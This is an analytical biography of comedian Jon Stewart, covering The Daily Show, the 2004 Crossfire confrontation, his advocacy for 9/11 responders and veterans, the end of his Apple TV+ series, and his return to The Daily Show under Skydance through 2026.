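# Jon Stewart's career: from The Daily Show to The Weekly Show podcast

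## Stand-up, early television and The Daily Show, 1987 to 2015

Jon Stewart (born 1962) is an American comedian, writer, producer and television host. He made his name on The Daily Show, a comedy programme in the form of a newscast that mocks both the day's events and the way journalists report them. He hosted it from 1999 to 2015 on Comedy Central, an American cable channel. He later made The Problem with Jon Stewart for Apple's streaming service, and in 2024 he returned to The Daily Show for its Monday episodes and began a podcast, The Weekly Show. Unusually for a comedian, he had presidential candidates wanting to be his guests, and a news executive once publicly sided with him against a programme on the executive's own network. His influence is harder to establish than his admirers or critics tend to assume.

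### Stand-up and the MTV talk show

Stewart moved back to New York in 1986 to work in comedy clubs but took a year to find the nerve to go on stage. He made his debut at the Bitter End in 1987, then became a regular at the Comedy Cellar, where he developed his style over two years of going on last, at 2 a.m. His first television job, in 1989, was writing for Caroline's Comedy Hour. By his own account, his career only took off in March 1992, when he appeared on David Letterman's late-night show.

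MTV gave Stewart a half-hour talk show in October 1993. The Jon Stewart Show soon drew the channel's second-highest ratings, behind the cartoon Beavis and Butt-Head. In 1994 Paramount cancelled Arsenio Hall's late-night talk show and needed a replacement to sell to the local stations that had carried it. Viacom, which owned MTV, had just bought Paramount, so the company expanded Stewart's popular programme to an hour and put it into syndication, selling it station by station instead of running it on one network.

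Many of those stations had already moved Hall to 2 a.m. as his audience shrank, and Stewart inherited the time slot along with the contract. Ratings were dismal, and Paramount cancelled the show in June 1995. The late slot explains much of this, though Stewart also had to fill an hour, rather than thirty minutes on a youth channel. Letterman, the last guest, advised him not to confuse cancellation with failure.

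### How The Daily Show worked

Comedy Central had launched The Daily Show in 1996 with Craig Kilborn, a former sports anchor, behind the desk. Kilborn's version parodied the manner of television news, and much of its material was celebrity gossip and strange local stories. When Kilborn left for a late-night show on CBS, Stewart took over, on 11 January 1999, as host, writer and co-executive producer. (An executive producer has authority over a programme's content, staff and budget.)

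The Daily Show turned to politics gradually under Stewart. Every guest in his first three weeks was an entertainer, and most had something to promote. Michael J. Fox appeared on the first night and Carmen Electra on the eighth. Over the following year, Stewart and the writers turned from oddballs in the news to politicians and the reporters who covered them. Their coverage of the 2000 election, titled Indecision 2000, won a Peabody Award, a major American broadcasting prize, and their coverage of the 2004 campaign won another.

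An episode lasted half an hour and opened with a monologue, in which Stewart commented from the desk on a montage of news clips. Then a correspondent, a comedian playing a reporter or an expert, would join him at the desk, stand in front of a fake backdrop of Baghdad or the White House, or present a filmed report. An interview filled most of the remaining time. The Pew Research Center also listed a brief check-in with Stephen Colbert, a former correspondent whose own show followed, and the Moment of Zen, a short closing clip.

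The programme made its arguments largely through editing. The staff would set a politician's statement beside the same politician's opposite statement from a few years earlier, or cut together anchors from several channels using the same phrase, and Stewart often just looked puzzled in response. Most of the programme's criticism of the press came indirectly, through these clips, which makes it hard to count. Pew Research Center's *Journalism, Satire or Just Laughs?* (2008), an analysis of the 2007 episodes, found that the media were the direct subject of only 8 per cent of the content, more than double the 3 per cent in the mainstream press but less than the programme's reputation would suggest.

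The method also left gaps in the programme's news coverage. Six topics took up 69 per cent of its time, according to Pew Research Center (2008), against 60 per cent for the top six in the news media generally. A bridge collapse in Minneapolis that killed 13 people accounted for 55 per cent of mainstream coverage on 2 August 2007, but The Daily Show never mentioned it. The programme also barely covered the killings at Virginia Tech, the largest story of any week that year. Such events are hard to joke about, but anyone who relied on Stewart alone for news would have had an incomplete picture of 2007.

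Comedy Central funded the programme and paid Stewart well. Forbes put his earnings at $14 million a year in 2008, and TV Guide estimated them at $25 to $30 million in 2013, the most of any late-night host.

### Crossfire, 15 October 2004

Crossfire was CNN's long-running debate programme, in which one host "from the left" and another "from the right" argued with guests and each other. Less than three weeks before the presidential election between George W. Bush and John Kerry, its hosts Paul Begala and Tucker Carlson gave Stewart the whole half-hour. He was promoting a humorous civics textbook, and they expected him to be funny.

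Stewart told the hosts of Crossfire that their programme was "hurting America", a line that became famous. In the transcript, CNN's *Jon Stewart's America* (2004), he argued that politicians come to interviews with marketing and strategy, and that the public needs journalists to get them to drop it. Crossfire gave each party's strategy a defender, so in Stewart's view the hosts were helping the politicians they claimed to be grilling. Begala objected that Crossfire was a debate show, and that complaining about it was like complaining that The Weather Channel reduces everything to a storm front. Stewart replied that he would love to see a debate show, but that calling Crossfire one was like calling professional wrestling an athletic competition.

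His best example was "spin alley", the area where campaign staff tell reporters who won a debate. Begala replied that those people sincerely believed in their candidate. Stewart agreed, but said their arguments were still dishonest because they thought the end justified the means. The insults got more attention (he called Carlson a dick shortly before a commercial break), but the two sides really disagreed about whether believing in a candidate excuses saying whatever helps him.

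Carlson responded by criticising Stewart's recent interview with Kerry. He pointed out that Kerry would not come on Crossfire, then read aloud some of Stewart's questions, including how Kerry was holding up, whether it was hard not to take the attacks personally, and whether he had ever flip-flopped. Carlson asked why Stewart had not asked a real question. Stewart answered that he hadn't realised news organisations looked to Comedy Central "for their cues on integrity". He said that Carlson was on CNN, whereas the show that led into The Daily Show was "puppets making crank phone calls".

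As a reply to Carlson, the defence works. If Stewart flattered Kerry, that is a fault in Stewart's interview, and Crossfire is no more honest for it. Brendan Nyhan, then a co-editor of Spinsanity, a website about political spin, made much the same argument at the time: Begala and Carlson were the ones with the allegedly serious political programme, so why couldn't they get it right? (He disclosed that Stewart had hosted his co-editor and praised their book.)

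It works much less well as an account of what Stewart was doing. Kerry accepted the programme without pointed questions and turned down the one that had them. The political scientists Baumgartner and Morris (2006) note in *The Daily Show Effect* that candidates see entertainment talk shows as an excellent chance to display their personalities, and that several presidential hopefuls visited The Daily Show in 2003 and 2004. So the friendly interview was part of a campaign's strategy, just as Stewart complained Crossfire was. His own show had even mocked such interviews. Before he walked on, CNN played a Daily Show clip in which interviewers asked Kerry how he stayed in shape, and Stewart said it was "like Nerf Crossfire", a reference to a brand of soft foam toys.

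Stewart wasn't speaking as a comedian that afternoon either. He said he had come to confront the hosts, and when Carlson told him to be funny, he refused: "I'm not going to be your monkey." A comedian who lectures journalists on their duty to public debate and also interviews a presidential nominee owes viewers something, though surely less than a news channel does.

### The end of Crossfire

On 5 January 2005 Jonathan Klein, the new head of CNN's American network, said that Carlson was leaving and that he would drop Crossfire as a separate programme. Klein placed himself "more firmly in the Jon Stewart camp" in an interview with the Associated Press (CBS News, *'Crossfire' Takes A Bullet*). He told The New York Times that he agreed "wholeheartedly" with Stewart's "overall premise" (quoted in Crooked Timber, *One in the bag for Jon Stewart*, 2005). He also told the media reporter Howard Kurtz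 that Stewart had a good point about the noise level of such shows, which did "nothing to illuminate the issues of the day" (read out by Kurtz in CNN, *Big-Name Anchors Report From Tsunami-Ravaged Asia; 'CROSSFIRE' Goes Off Air*, 2005).

People have since credited Stewart with ending Crossfire, and Klein's words support the claim that Stewart influenced him, or at least gave him a respectable reason to cancel it. But the programme was already struggling. CNN had moved it from prime time to the afternoon in 2002, and CBS News put its average audience at 447,000, down 21 per cent on the previous season. Klein also said that he would have dropped it whether or not Carlson stayed. He was a new executive who wanted to get away from "head-butting debate shows", and he might well have made the same decision without Stewart's influence.

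Some critics thought the decision was wrong. Verne Gay, a television writer at Newsday, told Kurtz it was "nutty" to throw away a strong brand that CNN could have improved. Michael Kinsley, a former Crossfire host, defended the format on the public radio programme On the Media. He argued that openly partisan hosts could press a politician until he said something interesting or visibly dodged, and that this was more honest than an interviewer pretending to have no views. That answers Stewart better than either host did on the day, though it depends on the hosts pressing their own side as well. Klein's change of heart did not last at CNN, which relaunched Crossfire on 9 September 2013, according to Pew Research Center's *Return of CNN ‘Crossfire’ injects more opinion into evening cable news* (2013).

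Stewart made a similar complaint about financial television on 4 March 2009, when he played clips of presenters on CNBC, the business news channel, talking up companies that then collapsed. Jim Cramer, who hosted the channel's stock-picking show Mad Money, came on The Daily Show on 12 March, and Stewart confronted him with old footage in which Cramer described how hedge funds could manipulate share prices. Cramer conceded that he could do better. Stewart had conducted the kind of hard interview that he had told Carlson was not his job.

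### The 9/11 responders' health law

Stewart's clearest effort to achieve a particular result began in December 2010 with the James Zadroga 9/11 Health and Compensation Act, a bill to provide medical care and compensation to people who had fallen ill after working in the ruins of the World Trade Center. The House of Representatives had passed it in September, but Republicans in the Senate then blocked it with a filibuster. Stewart devoted most of his last programme of the year, on 16 December, to the bill. He mocked the broadcast networks for ignoring it and spoke with four responders, all of them ill, who responded to clips of senators explaining the delay.

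The Senate passed the bill six days later, and President Obama signed it in January 2011. The White House and much of the press credited Stewart with bringing the filibuster to public notice, and The New York Times compared him to Edward R. Murrow, the CBS broadcaster who took on Senator Joseph McCarthy in 1954. Stewart seems to deserve credit for the attention, but it is harder to credit him with the law. Responders and New York's members of Congress had campaigned for it for years, and in the last days its sponsors cut the cost from $7.4 billion in the House version to roughly $4.3 billion to win over Republican objectors. Stewart probably made obstruction more embarrassing, but nobody can say whether the cheaper bill would have passed without him.

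The law was temporary, and Stewart returned to the subject after leaving the programme. On 7 December 2015 he appeared as a guest of his successor, Trevor Noah, and tried to reunite the 2010 panel. Only one of the four men, the firefighter Kenny Specht, could attend, as two were too ill and one had died. Stewart had also been visiting congressional offices with responders. Later that month Congress extended the health programme for 75 years but the compensation fund for only five.

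By 2019 that fund was running short and its administrator had begun to cut payments sharply. Stewart testified to a House subcommittee alongside responders on 11 June and attacked Congress for the empty seats in front of him. The full Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously the next day, the Senate passed it by 97 votes to 2 in July, and the fund now runs until 2092. These margins suggest that the bill had been held back more by neglect than by opposition, and publicity works well against neglect. New York City gave Stewart its Bronze Medallion that year for "helping" to pass the bill, and the evidence doesn't support giving him much more credit than that.

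### Three attempts to measure his influence

To get beyond such anecdotes, Baumgartner and Morris, both at East Carolina University, ran an experiment on college students. One group watched Daily Show clips about Bush and Kerry, and another watched campaign coverage from the CBS Evening News. Students who saw Stewart's jokes tended to rate both candidates more negatively, even after accounting for party loyalty and demographics. They were also more cynical about the electoral system and the news media, but more confident that they could understand politics.

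The two researchers inferred from this that the programme might reduce support for political institutions among young people who were already disinclined to take part. That inference goes beyond the experiment, which measured students' opinions after they watched clips but not whether they later voted. University students are also a narrow sample of the audience. Greater cynicism about the news media is harmful only if the media deserved more trust than they were getting, which Stewart would have disputed. A Washington Post headline about the study read "Jon Stewart, Enemy of Democracy?", and Morris insisted in Bohemian's *Minor Threat* (2006) that he and his co-author had never accused Stewart of "poisoning democracy".

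In *No joke*, Fox, Koloen and Şahin (2007) compared The Daily Show's coverage of the 2004 party conventions and first presidential debate with that of the nightly newscasts on ABC, CBS and NBC. According to dates given in the political blog Progress Pond, the convention sample covered 26 to 30 July and 30 August to 3 September. Julia Fox told the Indiana Daily Student (2006) that the team had coded all the video and audio about the election for indicators of substance, such as references to issues. The Daily Show contained more humour than substance, while the network newscasts contained more hype, such as references to polls, than substance. The researchers found the same amount of substance in both, whether they counted by story or by whole half-hour programme.

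Admirers liked to quote this as proof that Stewart was as good as the news. Fox's own summary, in Informed Comment (2015), was that the programmes were equally substantive, "which is to say, not very substantive at all". Network stories were also shorter, so substance made up a larger share of each one, a limitation acknowledged in the paper in a passage that Indiana University (2006) quoted in its press release. The sample also came from the middle of a presidential campaign, when Stewart's favourite subject was the day's main news. The result would have been very different in a week when the main story was, for example, a bridge collapse.

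In April 2019 Ethan Porter of George Washington University and Thomas Wood of Ohio State University published a paper in Electoral Studies estimating that Stewart's departure had raised Donald Trump's county-level vote share by 1.1 per cent in 2016, but they withdrew it in May. According to Fox News (2019), they compared the programme's ratings across the country with county voting in 2012 and 2016, on the theory that fewer people watched Noah and that the loss of viewers helped Trump.

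Readers caught the mistake when they noticed that the fall in ratings in one of the paper's charts looked too small to produce such an effect, Wood told Retraction Watch (*This is how science works*, 2019). The researchers had drawn the chart separately, from correct data, but in the data for the statistical model they had added up several years of ratings instead of averaging them as intended, which inflated the numbers. With the error fixed, changes in the audiences of Stewart and Colbert were not "important correlates" of the Trump vote, Wood wrote in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Academics withdraw study claiming Jon Stewart helped Trump in 2016*. Fixing the error removed the only number anyone had put on the idea that Stewart's departure swung votes to Trump, though it doesn't prove that he never influenced a voter in sixteen years.

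### The departure

Stewart announced at a taping on 10 February 2015 that he would leave, and Comedy Central chose Noah, a South African comedian, to replace him. The last episode, on 6 August, ran for more than an hour. Colbert, Steve Carell, John Oliver, Samantha Bee and many other former correspondents returned, and some of Stewart's regular targets, including Hillary Clinton, John McCain and the Fox News host Bill O'Reilly, sent video messages. Bruce Springsteen and the E Street Band performed at the end. Stewart did not host the programme again until February 2024.

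## The Problem with Jon Stewart and the break with Apple, 2021 to 2023

Stewart's first planned project after The Daily Show was a series of daily animated shorts parodying a cable news network. It was to begin the four-year deal he signed with HBO in 2015. Quartz reported that HBO hoped to launch the shorts before the 2016 election, but none had appeared by then, and the two sides dropped the project in May 2017. In a joint statement quoted in Segarra (2017), *HBO Just Scrapped Jon Stewart’s New Animated Show*, they blamed technical problems with production and distribution that the "quick turnaround" made too difficult. Stewart then wrote and directed Irresistible (2020), a comedy film in which a Democratic strategist, played by Steve Carell, goes to a small Wisconsin town to run a mayoral candidate's campaign.

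### An hour on one subject

In October 2020, Apple announced that Stewart would return to current affairs as part of a multi-year production deal. It paid for The Problem with Jon Stewart and released it on Apple TV+, its subscription streaming service. Stewart was the host and one of four executive producers. Another, Brinda Adhikari, came from network news and ran the production. Apple gave Stewart creative control, according to Goldman's CNN report on the cancellation, *Jon Stewart’s show on Apple is over because of disagreements about China*.

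Each episode lasted an hour and dealt with one subject. Stewart introduced it from a desk, with jokes and news clips, then talked to a panel of people who lived with the problem or worked on it. He also interviewed someone with power over it, such as Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen on the economy or Shell chief executive Ben van Beurden on climate change. In a weekly companion podcast, Stewart and his staff followed up on the episodes and discussed other topical subjects.

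Stewart later explained the idea on The Town, a podcast about the entertainment business. Cult of Mac's *Jon Stewart reveals what really ended his Apple TV+ show* reports him saying that The Daily Show had been about the weather, and that he wanted the new programme to look at the climate that caused it. This meant much more reporting and far fewer episodes. Apple released 20 between 30 September 2021 and 6 April 2023, about as many as The Daily Show made in five weeks.

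Early reviews were mixed. The Daily Beast's *Does Jon Stewart Still Want to Be Funny?* described the awkward silence that met his first joke, from an audience kept small by the pandemic. Goldman reported that some critics found his guests boring and thought the programme an angrier, less funny version of Last Week Tonight, the HBO show hosted by the former Daily Show correspondent John Oliver. The A.V. Club's *The Problem With Jon Stewart’s new talk show* counted four former Daily Show correspondents with talk shows of their own, all of which owed something to Stewart. He seems to have agreed with much of the criticism. Gruber (2024), a technology blogger summarising the Town interview, wrote that Stewart admitted the first season "more or less stunk".

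Apple published no viewing figures. The measurement firm Samba TV estimated that 180,000 American homes watched the first episode within a week and only 40,000 watched the fifth, in March 2022, a fall of 78 per cent. An episode of Oliver's show that month reached 844,000, according to BloombergQuint's *Jon Stewart’s Struggles Add to List of Streaming Talk Show Flops*. Stewart's numbers were poor, though Apple had left nearly four months between the fourth and fifth episodes, which probably reduced the fifth's audience. An unnamed source had told Entertainment Weekly the previous autumn that the programme was Apple's most popular unscripted series, ahead of Oprah Winfrey's. Both claims can be true, since Apple TV+ was a small service with few unscripted series.

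The second season did better, at least online. According to Goldman, Stewart's interview about guns with Nathan Dahm, a Republican state senator from Oklahoma, drew tens of millions of views on social media. The season also earned an Emmy nomination for outstanding talk series. The number of those viewers who subscribed to Apple TV+ is unknown. A clip that spreads on other companies' platforms helps Stewart's argument more than it helps Apple, which paid for the show.

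### Burn pits and the PACT Act

The first episode was about burn pits, the open areas where American forces in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere burned their rubbish, including plastic and electronic waste. Many veterans blamed the fumes for later illnesses. To receive disability benefits, they had to show that the exposure had caused the illness, which is very hard to prove for one person's cancer years later. The Department of Veterans Affairs denied 78 per cent of burn-pit claims between 2007 and 2020. Veterans on Stewart's panel described treatment that the department would not fully cover without that proof. Stewart then interviewed Denis McDonough, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs.

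Congress changed the standard in August 2022 with the Honoring our PACT Act. The law added more than 20 conditions to the list of illnesses the department presumes were caused by military service, so a veteran with one of them no longer has to prove its cause. It also made more veterans eligible for health care, required the department to screen veterans for toxic exposure, and extended the presumptions for radiation and for Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost at $300 billion over ten years in an early estimate.

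Stewart did not start this effort. Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, had introduced the House bill in June 2021, three months before the episode came out. Stewart campaigned for it, as he had for the 9/11 responders, and spoke at a press conference on Capitol Hill on 29 March 2022. (An Associated Press photograph of him there later illustrated Newser's *Jon Stewart's New Talk Show Is Reportedly a 'Flop'* (2022).)

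The Senate passed the bill in June by 84 votes to 14, but a technical fault forced a second vote. On 27 July, 25 Republicans switched sides and blocked it. They objected to a provision that made some existing veterans' spending mandatory, and so no longer subject to yearly approval, although the provision had been in the bill when they voted for it. Many Democrats and veterans suspected that the Republicans were retaliating because Democratic leaders had announced a deal on a separate spending bill just after the Senate passed a bipartisan technology bill. Dozens of veterans camped outside the Capitol for five days. Stewart joined them and publicly attacked the senators who had switched. On 2 August the Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 11.

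The bill's text did not change between the two votes, so these senators, unlike the objectors to the 9/11 health law, got no concession in it. Public pressure is a much better explanation for their retreat. Stewart was part of that pressure, and his fame probably brought cameras to the protest. But sick veterans sleeping outside the Capitol were a strong news story even without him, and few senators needed to be persuaded of the bill's merits, since it had won 84 votes in June.

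### The reports of October 2023

Apple and Stewart ended the programme weeks before they were due to tape a third season. The New York Times broke the news on 19 October 2023, and Pixel Envy's *‘The Problem With Jon Stewart’ Is Ending* quotes the passage most relevant to the AI question. Two unnamed people said that Stewart and Apple executives had disagreed over topics and guests. The claim about AI is indirect and comes from one unnamed person with knowledge of a staff meeting that day, who said Stewart had told his staff that the executives were worried about possible topics related to China and AI.

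Goldman's report for CNN had more sources, citing multiple staff members with whom Stewart had discussed the matter. It said Apple had concerns about the subjects of three planned shows, which included China, Israel and AI. Stewart had also told staff that he was increasingly frustrated by Apple's resistance to his guests and subjects, despite the creative control it had given him. The staff members' accounts make it fairly certain what Stewart said, but they were repeating his version of the dispute.

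According to The Hollywood Reporter's unnamed sources, the talks broke down after Apple told Stewart that the two sides had to be "aligned" on topics and threatened to cancel the show. They said he walked away rather than be "hamstrung". Goldman reported that the sides had agreed to part. Both accounts could well be right if Apple set conditions that it knew Stewart might refuse.

Apple did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and did not immediately respond to one from the news agency AFP, whose story ran in Hong Kong Free Press (2023). Goldman noted that China accounted for nearly a fifth of Apple's sales and that Tim Cook, its chief executive, had visited the country the week before. This makes a commercial motive plausible, especially for the China episode, but nobody at Apple has confirmed it.

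### Questions from Congress

On 15 November 2023 the two senior members of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. They asked for a briefing by 15 December and for a public commitment that Apple TV+ would welcome material critical of China's government. They wrote that companies could choose their own content, but that a foreign power's "coercive tactics" should not influence the choice, even indirectly.

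*Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Seek Info From Apple on Cancellation of Show* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023) includes the full letter. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi relied on reports in the Times and The Hollywood Reporter and gave no new evidence about the programme. They qualified their concern with "if these reports are accurate" and mentioned AI only in a quotation from the Times. Apple did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, according to *Apple cancelled Jon Stewart’s show, and now lawmakers want to know* (Turner and Gurman, 2023).

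### What Stewart has said himself

Stewart first gave his side in public in February 2024, on CBS Mornings, just before he returned to The Daily Show. He said he had expected to cover that year's election on Apple TV+, but Apple "didn't want me to say things that might get me in trouble". Morris (2024), in *Jon Stewart confirms Apple canceled his show*, reported this as confirmation that executives had cancelled the programme because they feared what he might say during the 2024 elections. Stewart's words were vaguer than that, and the remarks Morris quoted did not mention AI or China.

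He was more specific on The Daily Show on 1 April 2024, when his guest was Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law. Stewart told her that he had wanted to interview her on a podcast and that Apple had asked him not to. "They literally said, 'Please don't talk to her,'" he added. He had opened the episode with a monologue on AI, and he told Khan that Apple "wouldn't let us do even that dumb thing". Khan answered that this showed the danger of concentrating so much power and decision-making in a few companies. Apple did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Two days later, it did not immediately respond to a request from the Los Angeles Times for *Jon Stewart continues ‘Daily Show’ comeback with a major dig* (2024).

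Some reports, including *Jon Stewart says Apple refused to let him discuss artificial intelligence* (Morris, 2024), wrongly placed the Khan interview on the television programme. Stewart said "podcast", and CNN correctly identified it as the companion podcast. The October reports concerned planned television episodes, so Apple's request about Khan isn't evidence of what was wrong with the third season. If Stewart described the request accurately, it does show that the company tried to influence his choice of guests on the podcast too. He did not tell Khan whether the AI material Apple had turned down was a script, a finished segment or just an idea.

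Stewart gave his fullest account of the break on The Town in June 2024, starting with an interview about inflation for a March 2023 episode. His guest was Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary who favoured raising interest rates to bring prices down, even if people lost their jobs. Stewart argued that corporate profits were driving much of the inflation. Summers asked whether he was accusing Apple of price gouging, and Stewart replied that he was suggesting all of them did it, according to Cracked's *Jon Stewart v. Apple*. The studio audience cheered. Apple executives then came to the dressing room and asked whether he planned to use the exchange.

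They argued about it for a couple of weeks before the episode came out. Stewart said this was when he realised that "our aims do not align". He said the trouble grew when executives saw the plans for the third season, and he concluded that "everything was going to be a fight". He insisted that Apple "didn't censor me" and was within its rights, because any company that employs a comedian will step in once it thinks he is hurting sales. Gruber noted that Apple had paid the staff for the whole cancelled season, which he called nearly unheard of in the industry.

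Stewart has since spoken more harshly about Apple. On The Weekly Show in May 2026, while Cook was travelling to China with President Trump, Stewart said that Apple had made the programme "untenable" and compared his time at the company to an abusive relationship. He first said that Apple had fired him, then corrected himself. According to The Daily Beast, he said he left because the company had told him that to stay he would have to disown everything he held dear.

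### Whether AI was a cause

AI was very probably one of the subjects in dispute. Stewart told his staff so before he had any reason to shape the story for an audience, and several of them repeated it to CNN. Six months later, he said on air that Apple had blocked him from covering AI. These reports are consistent with each other. Apple has had plenty of chances to deny them and hasn't, though that is weak evidence because companies often decline to discuss such things.

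It is much harder to show that AI ended the programme. By Stewart's account, the relationship had started to fail over an interview about inflation and company profits, months before Apple saw the plans for an AI episode. That interview still came out with the accusation against Apple in it, so executives were willing to lose some arguments. The accounts don't include what Stewart meant to say about AI in the third season, or which part of it worried executives. A general unease at Apple about criticism that touched its own business would explain all of these disputes better than a particular fear of AI would.

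Retellings have simplified the story. Redmond (2026), in *Is Jon Stewart Trying To Force a Fight With Skydance*, wrote that Stewart "famously blew up" his programme when Apple tried to censor an episode on AI and China. CNN had listed AI and China as subjects for separate shows, and Stewart has said that Apple did not censor him. If he had agreed to drop the AI episode, he and Apple would still have had to agree on China, Israel and the guest list, and it seems unlikely that they would have.

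## The Monday return to The Daily Show, 2024 to 2026

On 24 January 2024, Comedy Central announced that Stewart would return to host The Daily Show on Mondays through that year's presidential election. Correspondents would take turns hosting the other three nights. Stewart also became an executive producer of every episode.

Comedy Central had not found a replacement for Trevor Noah, who left in December 2022. During 2023 it tried out guest hosts, mostly for a week at a time, until a writers' strike took the programme off the air from May to October. The trade press reported that Hasan Minhaj, a former correspondent, was the favourite for the permanent job. In September The New Yorker reported that he had made up parts of the autobiographical stories in his stand-up, and Comedy Central resumed its search. Hiring Stewart for Mondays gave the network a star for the election without having to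 choose a permanent host, and the programme still doesn't have one.

Five correspondents now share the other nights: Ronny Chieng, Josh Johnson, Jordan Klepper, Michael Kosta and Desi Lydic. The A.V. Club's *Weekly Daily Show host Jon Stewart to stay on yearly through 2028* credited the rotation with making the programme more varied and original. *Jon Stewart Discusses AI Dangers, Interviews Lina Khan, Who Apple Blocked* (Rowles, 2024) noted early on that Stewart's own episodes owe a lot to his Apple series. He often covers one large subject and then interviews someone who knows about it. On 26 February 2024, for example, he gave a monologue on the war in Gaza and then asked the journalists Murtaza Hussain and Yair Rosenberg how peace might be possible.

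### Biden, Trump and the first episode

Stewart opened his first episode back, on 12 February 2024, with "Now, where was I?" Four days earlier the special counsel Robert Hur had declined to charge President Biden over classified documents, partly because he thought a jury would see an elderly man with a poor memory. Biden was 81 and Trump was 77. Stewart pointed out that they were the oldest people ever to run for president, breaking the record they had set in 2020.

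Stewart made fun of Democrats who insisted that Biden was impressively sharp in private, and asked why nobody had filmed it. He answered Republicans who were enjoying Hur's report with clips of Trump failing to remember things under oath. He argued that candidates have to reassure voters about their age, and that voters have no duty to avoid the subject.

Many on the left were furious that Stewart had joked about both Biden and Trump in one monologue, which they thought made Biden's age look comparable to Trump's attempt to overturn the last election. Mary Trump, Donald Trump's niece and critic, called this kind of talk a potential disaster for democracy. Stewart replied the following Monday with a sarcastic apology for describing what he had seen with his own eyes, and complained that it had only been one show. He then spent much of the episode on Tucker Carlson, his old opponent from Crossfire,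 who had been to Moscow to interview Vladimir Putin.

Stewart had given a better answer in the first episode, when he said high stakes were a reason to examine Trump's opponent more closely. Later events supported this argument. Biden's age became impossible to ignore in his debate with Trump on 27 June, and he withdrew on 21 July, leaving his party about three months to campaign for someone else. The complaint about proportion is fairer as a criticism of the first episode than of the weeks after it. On 11 March Stewart attacked conservatives who professed patriotism while backing Trump's authoritarian rhetoric, and on 25 March he went through the fraud case over Trump's property valuations.

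### Audience and awards

About 1.85 million people watched Stewart's first episode back, roughly half on Comedy Central and the rest on sister channels that aired it at the same time. It was the programme's largest audience since 2018, though curiosity about his return must explain some of the increase.

Later figures are harder to interpret. *Jon Stewart Signs Multi-Year 'Daily Show' Deal Through 2028* (Rosenzweig, 2026) reports that, according to Skydance, the programme had just had its best third quarter since 2018 and its social media accounts had drawn 1.9 billion views in 2026, more than any other cable programme's. The figures cover all four nights, so they don't isolate Stewart's contribution, and the quarterly comparison goes back only to Noah's years as host, not to Stewart's first run.

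The Daily Show won the Emmy for outstanding talk series in September 2024. It had won the same award that January for Noah's last season, so the September win is weak evidence that Stewart rescued the programme. *Jon Stewart Will Continue Hosting 'The Daily Show' Through 2028* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the show won two more Emmys in September 2026.

### The Late Show, Skydance and three renewals

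Stewart's original commitment ran through the 2024 election. On 28 October 2024, a week before the vote, Comedy Central extended it to December 2025. As that contract neared its end, Stewart had insulted the channel's existing owner on air, and the channel was about to change hands.

In July 2025 CBS announced it would end The Late Show, hosted by Stephen Colbert. CBS and Comedy Central both belonged to Paramount, which needed the Trump administration's approval for its takeover by Skydance, a film and television company run by David Ellison. Paramount had just agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over a CBS News interview. Colbert had called the payment a bribe three days before the cancellation was announced. Paramount said its reasons for ending the show were "purely financial".

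Stewart didn't believe it. In his monologue on 21 July, he accepted that late-night television was losing money but suggested that Paramount had taken the easiest path to its merger. He blamed a general fear of Trump among American institutions more than any direct order, and ended by leading a gospel choir in singing that those institutions could go fuck themselves. Redmond thought this came close to daring Paramount to fire Stewart.

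The timing makes Stewart's suspicion reasonable, but press reports put the Late Show's losses at about $40 million a year, which is a good reason to end a programme under any president. Both explanations may be correct, since a company with a real financial problem can still choose a convenient week to act. Stewart was also not a neutral judge. He was Colbert's friend and an executive producer of his show, according to CP24's *Jon Stewart to stay at ‘The Daily Show’ through the 2028 election* (2026).

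Just before Skydance completed the takeover in August 2025, Stewart joked that nobody had told him not to get too comfortable in his office, and that he had been "kicked out of" worse establishments. That October he told David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, that the new owners had "already done things that I'm upset about". He wondered whether a man with integrity would leave or stay and fight, and settled on working without compromise "until they tell you to leave". Boykin-Patterson (2026) collected these remarks in *Jon Stewart Makes Major Announcement on His ‘Daily Show’ Future*.

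Skydance kept Stewart on, extending his contract to December 2026 about a week after the Remnick interview. On 19 October 2026 it announced another extension, to December 2028. This was his first deal of more than a year since his return, and it covers the next presidential election and nearly all the rest of Trump's term. Ellison had meanwhile hosted a dinner in Trump's honour and bought Warner Bros. Discovery, CNN's parent company. When asked about Trump after that merger, Ellison said it was important to talk to both sides and that "we don't want to politicize".

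Money probably explains the renewals better than tolerance does. Redmond quotes estimates from LateNighter, a trade site about late-night television, that cable and streaming providers pay between 20 and 30 cents a month for each of the 68 million homes that receive Comedy Central. That comes to between $13.6 million and $20.4 million a month before advertising revenue. The Daily Show and the cartoon South Park are the main reasons providers keep paying. Losing Stewart would have given them an argument for dropping the channel, though the income would not have disappeared immediately, because the other hosts would have carried on.

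The government also has less power over Comedy Central than over CBS, because the Federal Communications Commission licenses the broadcast stations that carry CBS but does not license cable channels. So the renewals are compatible with Stewart's account of the Late Show. Paramount could have cancelled a loss-making programme on its regulated network to please Trump, and Skydance could still have kept a profitable critic on cable.

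On 26 October 2026, a week after the last renewal, Stewart brought up Skydance's investors on air. While criticising Trump's ties to Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, he gave an exaggerated gulp and added, "By the way, Your Highness, thank you for your investment in Skydance." The audience groaned, hooted and clapped, and he promised the prince, "We'll make you proud." Ray (2026), in *Jon Stewart Stuns ‘Daily Show’ Crowd by Shouting Out Saudi Crown Prince*, described the rest of the monologue as an attack on Trump's record before the midterm elections.

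Redmond asked whether Stewart was trying to force the kind of fight that had ended his Apple show, though he doubted that Skydance would care. Two lines in a monologue about somebody else are weak evidence that Stewart wanted a fight. Reports of his renewal also don't mention Skydance making demands like those he had faced at Apple. The joke does show that he was willing to embarrass his employer over a large investor, days after signing a contract that made him harder to remove.

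### AI and jobs, 1 April 2024

Stewart's first long monologue on AI, a subject he said Apple had kept him from covering, was mainly about work. He criticized executives and investors who promise that AI will cure diseases and solve the climate crisis, and who speak just as freely about its ability to replace workers. He said earlier technologies had all promised "the utopian life without drudgery", but in reality "they come for our jobs". Rowles added that the industry had no answer for what people would do once unemployed.

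Stewart's history is only half right. Machines did put handloom weavers and telephone operators out of work, but total employment kept growing as new industries hired people. The workers who lost the old jobs often didn't get the new ones, though.

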